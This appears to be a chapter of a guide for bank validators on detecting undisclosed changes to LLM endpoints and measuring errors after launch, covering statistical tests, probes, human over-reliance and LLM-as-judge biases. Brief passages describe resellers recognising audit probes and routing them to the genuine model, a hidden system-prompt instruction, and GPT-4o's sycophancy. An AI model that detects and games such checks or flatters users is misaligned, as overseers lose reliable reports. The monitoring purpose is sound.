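A bank that cannot rely on a vendor's announcements can save a reference set of the model's answers when it validates the system and compare later answers with it. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The bank calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. If the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%, the bank concludes that something has changed. Running such tests regularly on an endpoint is called change detection.

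Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form for language models. If P(y | x) is the probability that the reference model answers prompt x with y, and Q(y | x) is the same probability today, the test looks for evidence against the hypothesis that

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test and every answer y.

The bank has no copy of the vendor's weights, so it must collect its reference answers from the endpoint, and those answers will reflect any fault the endpoint has at the time. On 31 August 2025, for example, up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were going to the wrong servers. If a bank had collected its reference answers that day, a later test might have flagged Anthropic's repair. Validators can reduce this risk by collecting the reference answers over several days.

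### Why the same request can get a different answer

Even with the temperature set to zero, an unchanged model can give different answers when two tokens are nearly tied, so the simple test of saving the answers and looking for any difference can raise false alarms.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) traces this to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. In a language model, the order can depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests the server is processing in the same batch.

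Kübler and colleagues cite experiments in which the accuracy of reasoning models varied by up to 9% after changes that should in theory have made no difference. A bank therefore has to compare how often each answer occurs, because treating every changed answer as a changed model would constantly raise false alarms.

### Rerunning a fixed test set

The invented bank already has 400 labelled serious complaints, of which the system caught 384. The obvious check is to run all 400 through the system again. Suppose the model has changed and its true recall has fallen from 96% to 92%, so that it misses 20 more serious complaints a week.

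If the validator treats the two runs as separate samples, the standard error of the difference in recall is

√(0.96 × 0.04/400 + 0.92 × 0.08/400) ≈ 0.017.

The four-point fall is about 2.4 standard errors, and a test at the 5% level requires 1.96. Because the observed fall will vary around four points, the test will detect the change only about two times in three.

Kübler and colleagues point out that this calculation wastes information, because both runs use the same cases. They recommend McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where the result changed. Suppose the model now misses 20 complaints it used to catch and catches four it used to miss. If the model's underlying recall had not changed, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.15% of the time. If changes really occurred in these proportions, the test would detect the fall in recall about nine times in ten. Kübler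 and colleagues used a one-sided version, which tests only for deterioration, to show that a drop of 0.79 percentage points across several benchmarks was far too large to be chance.

If recall fell from 96% to 94%, the system would miss ten more serious complaints a week. With only 400 complaints to compare, even the paired test would fail to detect that change more than half the time.

Complaints whose marks never change make the paired test longer but no more sensitive. Kübler and colleagues found they could cut one large benchmark almost in half and keep most of the questions whose results changed. The bank could rerun only its borderline complaints on most days. But the result would no longer estimate recall, and the smaller test could miss a large update's effect on complaints that used to be easy.

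### Comparing generated text

Some tests need no labels because they compare the text itself. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, measured simple features of each text, such as its number of words or how positive it sounded, and compared their distributions with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test statistic is

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁(x) is the share of reference texts with a value of x or less, F₂(x) is the same share for the new texts, and the maximum is over all values of x. If 30% of the reference texts have at most 20 words and 45% of the new ones do, D is at least 0.15.

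Word count and the share of long words were as good as much more elaborate measures at telling five OpenAI models apart. Dima and colleagues also mixed texts from two models to imitate an update that arrives while the bank is collecting its sample. With 11,000 texts in each sample, word count detected a three-point shift in the mix in 97% of comparisons but never detected a two-point shift. With 22,000 texts in each sample, it detected a two-point shift in 84% of comparisons.

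The method can also reveal a hidden instruction. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 fictional book reviews. They then added a line to the system prompt calling the model the "brightest and happiest LLM ever", preceded by a request to ignore that line. The distribution of sentiment in the reviews shifted clearly, although the reviews became less positive on average.

Testing several features at once increases the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so a bank that checked ten features at an overall level of 5% would flag a change in a feature only if its p-value were below 0.5%.

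These tests are of little use for a system that returns one word. If the bank also stores a short reason with each mark, it has 10,000 texts a week to compare. But a difference between one week's texts and the next could come from changes in the complaints as well as changes in the model, so the validator would have to send the same complaints both times.

Gao and colleagues' method needs fewer texts because it compares whole answers. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

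MMD = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).

A function called a kernel defines similarity. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. For one-word answers, the similarity is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the probability that the model marks the complaint "escalate" falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Two reference answers match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two new answers with 0.52, and one of each with 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. Without a change it would be zero, apart from sampling error.

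Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with about ten answers to each, to test models that they had compressed or watermarked. Their test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a change about three times in four. It also detected models that they had fine-tuned on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. A bank can therefore sometimes detect an update aimed at one task from answers to unrelated prompts.

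"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports an audit of 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test compared samples of each endpoint's output with samples from the weights Meta had published, and it flagged 11 endpoints as different. Some differed as much as a different model would, and every Perplexity endpoint failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Customers of a closed model have no published weights to compare against, but they can use the same test to compare an endpoint's current answers with its past ones.

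### Tracking log probabilities

An API that returns logprobs gives away much more per request than one that returns only text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test that needs a prompt of one letter, "x", and one token of output. The logprobs vary slightly from request to request, so the test compares averages:

1. The customer sends the prompt N times and records the logprobs of the likeliest first tokens. Later, the customer sends it another N times.
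2. Each response lists only the top few tokens. Where a token is missing from a response, the customer fills the gap with the lowest logprob in that response, because the missing value cannot be higher.
3. For each token i, the customer averages the logprobs in each group, which gives a₁(i) and a₂(i).
4. The test statistic is the average gap across all n tokens, S = (1/n) Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|.
5. The customer pools the 2N responses, shuffles them into two new groups of N and calculates S again, many times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the original.

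The last step is a permutation test. If the model has not changed, it doesn't matter which responses came first, so the original grouping should look like a random regrouping.

Suppose a model's probabilities for "escalate" and "routine" move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3. The logprobs move from −0.22 and −1.61 to −0.36 and −1.20, so S, their average absolute change, is about 0.27. If the logprobs vary little between requests, a few requests will reveal the shift. To have an 80% chance of detecting it from the answers alone, the validator would need about 290 runs before the change and 290 after.

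To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, 290 in all, by fine-tuning the models, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. The score, AUC, is the probability that a test statistic from an altered model exceeds one from an unaltered model, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | What the customer sends | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
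|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Benchmark questions | 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is better established than the difference in accuracy. But logprob tracking was much more sensitive to small changes. It could detect the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra questions could detect a change only when about 6% of the weights were deleted, and Model Equality Testing only when about half were. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one sample of each prompt an hour. Each test in the benchmark used ten samples, so a customer sampling at that rate would need ten hours to collect enough for one test.

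Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year.

Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

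All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which many companies host. The survey found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but it followed them for a combined 6.9 years only. That result is consistent with each endpoint changing substantially as often as every two or three years, and the strict threshold would have missed smaller changes. The survey did not include Anthropic.

### Inputs on which the model is undecided

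Logprob tracking does not work on most endpoints. When Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many vendors' models, only 23% returned logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the model's answers. The method uses "border inputs", prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are nearly tied.

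A small calculation shows why these prompts are so sensitive. If two tokens' scores differ by g and the temperature is T, the probability of the higher-scoring token is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)).

When the scores are tied, p is 0.5 at any temperature above zero. Suppose an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p moves to 0.5025, a change nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, p moves to 0.99995, and the model gives the same answer practically every time. If the scores had already differed by 1, p at this low temperature would have been almost exactly 1 before and after the update, and the customer could not have detected the change with this prompt.

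To find border inputs, the customer sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The customer then sends each of these 50 times to record how often each answer appears. A later check sends five of the prompts three times each and compares the share of each answer with that record. Even if the model hasn't changed, a prompt with two equally likely answers will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, so a single prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five would do so by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

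On an enlarged TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best alternative that used only answers scored 0.61 at about the same cost. Logprob tracking costs $0.14 a year, but that covers one request an hour, while B3IT's $2.20 covers a complete check every hour. Ten logprob requests an hour would cost $1.40 a year, which is much closer to B3IT's cost.

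Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of the 131 live endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had replaced a Mistral model with a different one twice the size. The researchers favoured cheap endpoints in both the search and the trial, so their results show little about how often the leading vendors change their models.

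A bank that uses one of those vendors may not be able to run B3IT, because many newer models do not let customers lower the temperature. But the validator can apply the same idea to complaints whose marks varied across the repeated runs during validation. If the model used to mark one of them "escalate" half the time and now always marks it "routine", something has probably changed. Unlike one-letter prompts, these complaints also resemble the bank's normal traffic.

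### Asking for a random number

Two methods from 2026 work at ordinary sampling temperatures. Both rely on the fact that language models favor certain answers when asked to choose at random, and that these biases differ between models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten simple requests, such as a request for a random number from 1 to 100, in four languages. In the typical case, 71% of a model's answers to a request were the same word.

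Bruckner used these answers to check whether an endpoint served the advertised model. With the threshold set to make both error rates equal, the check rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. Collecting the answers cost about $0.21 per model. A 7.3% error rate is tolerable when a customer is choosing a supplier, but a daily check would raise about 27 false alarms a year.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a similar test for customers of resellers, who may secretly substitute a cheaper model. They used five questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as letters, numbers or colours. They asked the genuine model each question 1,000 times and the suspect endpoint 50 times. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the number of times each answer occurred with the number expected if both sets came from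 the same model:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

This gives five p-values, which Miao and colleagues combine as follows:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(0.5 − pⱼ)], and p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

The formula keeps the combined p-value low when one result is strong and the other four are weak. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four each have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005, whereas a simple average would be 0.4.

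Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They report detailed error rates for four claimed models, and for those four the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. A test of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. A bank that buys directly from the vendor can use its own stored answers as the reference.

The results cover the replacement of one named model by another, which is easier to detect than a small update behind the same name. A fault that affects few requests would also be hard to detect with this test. Anthropic's misrouting initially affected 0.8% of requests, and at that rate only about two of the 250 requests would have gone to the wrong servers.

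### Eighty-eight false alarms a year

A bank that tested an unchanged endpoint every hour would run 8,760 tests a year. At the 1% significance level, about 88 of these would raise false alarms, or one every four days, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The bank could set a stricter threshold. To expect one false alarm a year, it would need a level of 1/8,760, or about 0.011%. It would also need more shuffles in a permutation test, because with 1,000 shuffles the smallest p-value above zero is 0.1%.

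Alternatively, the bank could keep the 1% level and confirm each alarm with a second test. If the second test used fresh requests, it would confirm only about one false alarm in 100, which leaves 0.88 a year. The extra requests would cost almost nothing. But if each test used the last 24 hourly responses and the bank repeated it an hour later, 23 of the 24 responses would be the same, so the second test would usually repeat a false alarm.

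Requiring a second test to confirm a change may delay its detection. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, two consecutive tests will both detect it 64% of the time. Hourly testing will still detect a lasting change soon, but a fault that lasts only an hour or two may be gone before the second test. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for monitoring in general, where a higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection.

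False alarms are more likely when someone checks a running average after every new result. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied this common practice at the 5% level to data in which nothing had changed, and it produced a false alarm in 75% of cases. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new result that something has changed, at odds that favour the monitor only if something has. If nothing has changed, the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the bank can check after every result and raise an alarm if the stake reaches 100.

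If a bank uses a second language model to grade the first one's answers (an LLM judge), a fall in the grades may mean that either model has changed. To tell which, Li proposes having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. A change in the monitored system cannot affect those answers, so a shift in their grades points to the judge. When Li replaced a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, this check identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

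### A detected change may not be a material one

For a validator, a change is material if it could alter the decision to approve the system. The tests above look for any change, and the most sensitive ones flag even changes no customer would care about. In the logprob survey, one of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how the endpoint converted tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same.

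Statistical distance is only a rough guide to how much a change matters. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of Llama endpoints and found that maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of statistical distance, explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a coding test. Some pairs gave very different answers but had similar scores, often because both did badly in different ways.

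Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed its settings or instructions in 26 ways. Adding a neutral system prompt or slightly changing the temperature triggered frequent alarms for some models. They classed other changes as large, including new personas and instructions to prefer certain options, but some of these large changes never triggered an alarm for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the system still works.

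A change confined to one kind of input is the most dangerous for the complaint system. Suppose an update makes the model miss every complaint about a carer emptying a customer's account, about ten serious complaints a week. Asking the model for a random number would not reveal this. The 400-complaint test set might not either, because it contains only about eight such cases. If ordinary variation also made four other results worse and four better, 12 results would have worsened and four improved, which is not a significant difference at the 5% level under McNemar's test. But the bank's separate set of 100 complaints about carers would make the failure obvious.

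Li found the same pattern in experiments on scored answers. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected a mild decline in one topic, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did. Tracking more groups requires a stricter threshold for each, so the bank should choose the few groups in which a missed complaint would do the most harm.

Including real complaints also helps detect new safety filters, which may block some complaints but won't block the letter "x".

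### When a probe does not work

Vendors can unintentionally block cheap probes. In September 2025, OpenAI blocked single-token requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output.

Hidden reasoning makes changes harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues could not use B3IT on two endpoints at Amazon Bedrock because the API hid the model's reasoning, so they could not see the first token the model produced. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning customers cannot switch off, along with some leading models that used 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer. Miao and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could and otherwise chose the lowest setting. If the bank's live system uses a higher setting, such a probe tests the model in a mode the bank does not use.

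A provider could also recognise probes and treat them differently. For example, a dishonest reseller might send well-known test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Bruckner's answer is to vary the wording of everyday questions so that a reseller cannot keep a list of them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method whose requests follow no recognisable pattern, but the method requires a local copy of the genuine model.

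A bank that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic has less reason to fear deliberate evasion, because discovery would badly damage either company. The provider is more likely to treat probes differently by accident. For example, some providers store answers and reuse them for repeated or similar requests, so a probe might keep receiving an old answer after the model has changed. Past complaints, sent through the bank's usual software and mixed with live ones, are the hardest probes to treat differently, whether on purpose or by accident.

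### From a cheap probe to partial re-validation

The bank should combine several tests, because no single one is cheap, sensitive and relevant to complaints at once. The costs below assume the bank uses GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens. The cost given for the test set excludes output tokens.

| Step | What the bank sends | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Five fixed-choice questions, 50 times each, directly to the endpoint | Daily | About $13 a year |
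| Fixed test set | 800 labelled complaints and the 100 about carers, through the whole system | Weekly, and after a confirmed alarm | About $94 a year |
| Partial re-validation | New complaints that specialists label | After a material change | Mostly specialists' time |

The probe's main advantage is speed. A daily probe run at a 0.1% significance level would raise a false alarm about once every three years. If the endpoint offers logprobs, the bank can use them instead and test more often.

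The weekly run should go ahead even when the probe finds nothing, because it can catch changes that affect only complaints. It also covers the bank's own prompt, retrieval and filters. If marks change but the probe finds nothing, the validator should first check whether someone at the bank has edited the prompt or replaced a policy document. The repeated runs from validation show how many marks vary when nothing has changed.

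When the test set shows a change, specialists should start with the complaints whose results changed. In the earlier example, these were 24 of the 400 serious complaints, which would take a little over an hour to read. If the 20 new misses have nothing in common, the bank needs a new estimate of overall recall. If most of them came from customers who write in broken English, the bank could label a new sample of those complaints and repeat the paired test of fluent and broken English, without having to review the system's purpose again.

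The bank should decide in advance which results will require it to validate the model again (its re-validation triggers). These might include a significant McNemar result on the 400 serious complaints, or more than five misses among the 100 about carers. An announced change of model or safety filter should also be a trigger, even if the model passes every test, because a two-point fall in recall can easily go undetected in a test set of 400 complaints.

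## How can errors be measured once the system is in use?

The complaints in the bank's fixed test set are all old. If fraudsters start imitating relatives' voices on the phone, the 400 serious test complaints may include no such case, and the system could pass every weekly run while missing the new cases. Breeden argues that for language models, continuous monitoring should replace validation before launch as the main control.

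Staff behaviour can also change after launch. Staff who handle routine complaints may at first read each one in full and pass on the occasional serious one. After six months of finding almost no serious complaints, they may start to skim. The system's recall would be the same, but its misses would do more harm. Informa Connect lists a related trigger for re-validation, when a system approved for drafting starts to inform decisions.

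Suppose the bank has improved its prompt since the original tests. Of 10,000 complaints a week, the system now flags 600 for escalation, of which 480 are serious and only 120 are routine. It misses 20 serious complaints among the other 9,400. Its recall is still 96%, but the bank sees only the 600 flagged complaints.

### Outcomes and stand-ins

An outcome is something that happened to a customer, such as a fraud loss. A stand-in measure is easier to observe and usually changes when the outcome does, but it can also change for other reasons.

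| Measure | Type | When the bank sees it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint upheld on appeal | Outcome | After months | Covers only customers who persist |
| Fraud loss | Outcome | After weeks or months | Prompt action may have prevented it |
| Staff override of a mark | Stand-in | Same day | Staff may accept wrong marks |
| User rating | Stand-in | Same day | May reward a pleasant answer over a correct one |
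| Number of complaints flagged | Stand-in | Same day | New false alarms can hide new misses |
| Length of the stored reason | Stand-in | Same day | Can change when accuracy does not |

User ratings were part of the training that made GPT-4o sycophantic in 2025, so a bank should not treat a rise in ratings as proof of quality. The number of flagged complaints is more useful, but only for detecting large changes. The weekly count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 24. If recall fell to 90%, the system would flag only 30 fewer complaints a week, a drop that could easily happen by chance.

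Outcomes are better evidence, but they arrive late. Suppose 30% of missed complaints come to light within four weeks, 60% within 12 weeks and 80% within six months, while the rest never do. If the system missed 20 complaints in one week, the bank would know about six after four weeks and 12 after 12 weeks. A chart of known misses would therefore always make recent weeks look better than they were. The bank can correct for this by comparing each week's count after the same delay, or by dividing the known misses by the share that should have emerged (6 / 0.3 = 20). Both methods fail if the delays change.

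Some outcomes never appear in the records. If a specialist freezes an account in time, no fraud loss follows, and the case may look like a false alarm. Customers in the worst difficulty may also be the least likely to complain again.

### How often do reviewers accept a wrong answer?

Specialists read all 600 flagged complaints and can override the mark. If they never made mistakes, they would override 120 marks a week. The actual number also depends on how readily they accept the system's marks.

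Shaw and Nave, researchers at Wharton, gave people reasoning problems and the option of consulting a chatbot programmed to be right on some problems and confidently wrong on others. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. If the bank's specialists behaved the same way, they would override about 24 of the 120 wrong marks and 35 of the 480 right ones. The override rate would be about 10%, half the true error rate, and most of the overrides would be mistakes.

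Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

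Supporting evidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician's first answer was right and the system's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the system, and in only eight of 23 where at least one did. There were few such cases, but they suggest a risk for any bank that shows specialists a policy passage beside each mark.

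Reviewers also catch some types of error more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules. A mistake about whether a complaint meets the bank's definition of "serious" is closer to the last kind.

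Beck and colleagues also found that participants rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct value themselves. A bank that makes specialists justify each override in writing should therefore expect fewer overrides. In their study, a bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. By contrast, Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave's participants were far more likely to reject wrong advice when they received both incentives and immediate feedback. The feedback may have mattered more than the incentives.

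*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants were as likely to follow a model that used gender and nationality as one that did not, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the first might lead them to discriminate.

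Not every study finds heavy reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and recorded over-reliance on wrong advice in only 9.0% of one group and 3.9% of the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A bank therefore cannot assume that an acceptance rate from someone else's experiment applies to its own system.

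Validators can estimate how many false alarms the specialists miss by planting complaints that are known to be routine but marked "escalate". Suppose they plant ten a week among the 600 complaints. If the specialists override only 60 of the 120 planted over 12 weeks, they are catching about half of the wrong marks, so the true number of false alarms is about twice the number they report.

The bank can also change what specialists see. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people who saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence adopted wrong answers more often than not. This problem did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. Before seeing the mark, a specialist could likewise record whether the customer alleges an unauthorised payment. Explanations are less dependable.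 In *Credit where credit is due*, the FCA, a UK regulator, tested explanations of AI credit decisions on consumers and found that the effect on people's ability to spot errors depended on the type of error.

### Errors among complaints that nobody reviews

Overrides reveal nothing about the 9,400 complaints that specialists do not read. Reading them all would take 470 hours a week at three minutes each. Suppose the specialists read a random 300 instead, which takes 15 hours. The probability that none of the 20 misses is in the sample is about

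(1 − 300/9,400)²⁰ ≈ 0.52.

In about half of all weeks, then, the bank would find no misses in its sample of 300. It could not conclude that there were none, because that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any miss rate up to about 1%. (The usual shortcut is to divide three by the sample size.) A rate of 1% would mean 94 misses, and recall would be 480 / (480 + 94), or about 84%.

Pooling several weeks narrows the range. Over 12 weeks, specialists would read 3,600 unflagged complaints and find about eight misses. The Wilson interval for the miss rate would then correspond to 11 to 41 misses a week and a recall of 92% to 98%. After a year, specialists would have spent 780 hours reading and found about 33 misses. The range for recall would then be 94.5% to 97.1%, which is not quite enough to prove that the system meets the bank's 95% standard. Pooling is valid only if the miss rate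 is stable, so the bank should start a new pool after any confirmed change to the model.

Specialists can learn more from the same amount of reading if they look harder where misses are likely. Suppose the bank sets apart about 400 unflagged complaints a week that a challenger model would escalate or that mention words such as "threat". This suspect group contains 14 of the 20 misses, and the other 9,000 complaints contain six. Specialists read 75 from the suspect group and 225 from the rest. Over 12 weeks they might find the following:

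| Group | Complaints per week | Read in 12 weeks | Misses found | Estimated misses per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 400 | 900 | 32 | 400 × 32/900 = 14.2 |
| Rest | 9,000 | 2,700 | 2 | 9,000 × 2/2,700 = 6.7 |
| Total | 9,400 | 3,600 | 34 | 20.9 |

Weighting each group by its real size, as in the last column, gives a recall of about 96%. Without the weights, 34 misses in 3,600 complaints would give an estimate of 89 misses a week and a recall of 84%, because suspect complaints make up a far larger share of the sample than of a normal week.

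This split roughly halves the variance of the estimate compared with a purely random sample, as doubling the amount of reading would. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the larger group, where finding two misses is consistent with an actual number anywhere from about two to 24 a week.

Specialists will also overlook some of the serious complaints the system missed, because so few of the complaints they are reading are serious. Validators can find out how many by planting complaints they know to be serious. If the specialists caught 144 of 180 planted complaints, or 80%, the estimate of 20.9 misses would rise to about 26, and recall would fall to just under 95%. Even that small correction could mean the system fails the bank's standard.

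### Grading with a language model

An LLM judge could read all 9,400 unflagged complaints for about $19 a week at $2 per million tokens, plus the charge for its answers. Breeden recommends giving the judge a list of specific statements to check, rather than a broad question such as whether a message is ethical, and sending doubtful cases to a person. For the complaint system, one statement might be "the customer does not report a payment they did not authorise".

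To measure the judge, specialists grade a sample without seeing its verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it passes. The judge's observed fault rate mixes real faults with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

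*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

Suppose the bank stores a short reason with each of its 10,000 weekly marks, and the judge flags 3% of the reasons as misstating the complaint. If the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.78, or about 1.3%. Only about 103 of the 300 flagged reasons were faulty, and the judge missed another 26 faulty ones.

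The corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. If specialists had estimated the judge's accuracy from 100 faulty and 400 sound reasons, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from zero to about 2.9%. Under the paper's rule for dividing a fixed amount of labelling, the bank should have graded about ten sound reasons for every faulty one, because small errors in specificity matter most when faults are rare.

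The bank might estimate the error rate more precisely without the judge. If specialists graded 500 reasons drawn at random and found six faulty, the interval would be about 0.6% to 2.6%, which is narrower than the interval obtained with the judge and the same number of human grades. Lee and colleagues show that a judge helps most when about half of the cases are faulty. On one set of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they examined beat human grading alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

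The judge is poor at estimating the number of missed complaints, which are rarer still, but good at finding them. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would pick out about 204 of the 9,400 unflagged complaints, including 16 of the 20 misses. If its specificity were 97.9% instead of 98%, the corrected estimate would be wrong by about 12 misses a week, more than half the true number. But specialists could read all 204 complaints in about ten hours, and one in 13 would be serious. The bank could use these complaints as its suspect group and keep reading a random sample of the rest.

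### How reliable are LLM judges?

Vendors and researchers often report how frequently a judge agrees with people, but this figure can be misleading. A judge that passed every stored reason in the example would agree with the specialists 98.7% of the time and find no errors. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, the judges matched human verdicts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

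Judges do better on some tasks than others. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), three judges decided whether two records described the same thing, and their agreement with human consensus ranged from a kappa of 0.74 to 0.87. The ranking of judges also changes with the task. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on a benchmark of objectively correct answers. A bank should therefore test candidate judges on its own complaints before choosing one.

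Three biases are well known:

- **Position.** Some judges favour the answer they read first or second. Norman and colleagues found a bias of 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points for Qwen 3 8B. The latter was also among the most consistent when it repeated a judgment, so repeatability is no proof of accuracy. A bank can largely avoid this bias by having the judge grade one complaint at a time.
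- **Length.** Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict. But Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added harmless padding to answers and measured a bias of roughly 13% for MiniMax models and 55% for a small Qwen model. Validators can check whether their judge is less accurate on long complaints.
- **Preference for its own kind.** In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

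A judge model may favour answers from its own family of models. This is a reason to use a judge from a different vendor, although models from different vendors also share many errors. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that the preference may arise partly because those answers are better. Comparing the judge with specialists, not just with other judges, helps to distinguish bias from a real difference in quality.

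Asking the same judge several times adds little accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that taking a majority of five votes raised one small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model kept making the same mistakes.

The judge's accuracy also depends on what it reads. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments on compliance tasks and found that elaborate records of how the work was done led some models to reject correct work. If the bank shows the judge the system's reasoning, it should measure specificity again, since a judge tested on marks alone may raise more false alarms when it also sees the reasoning.

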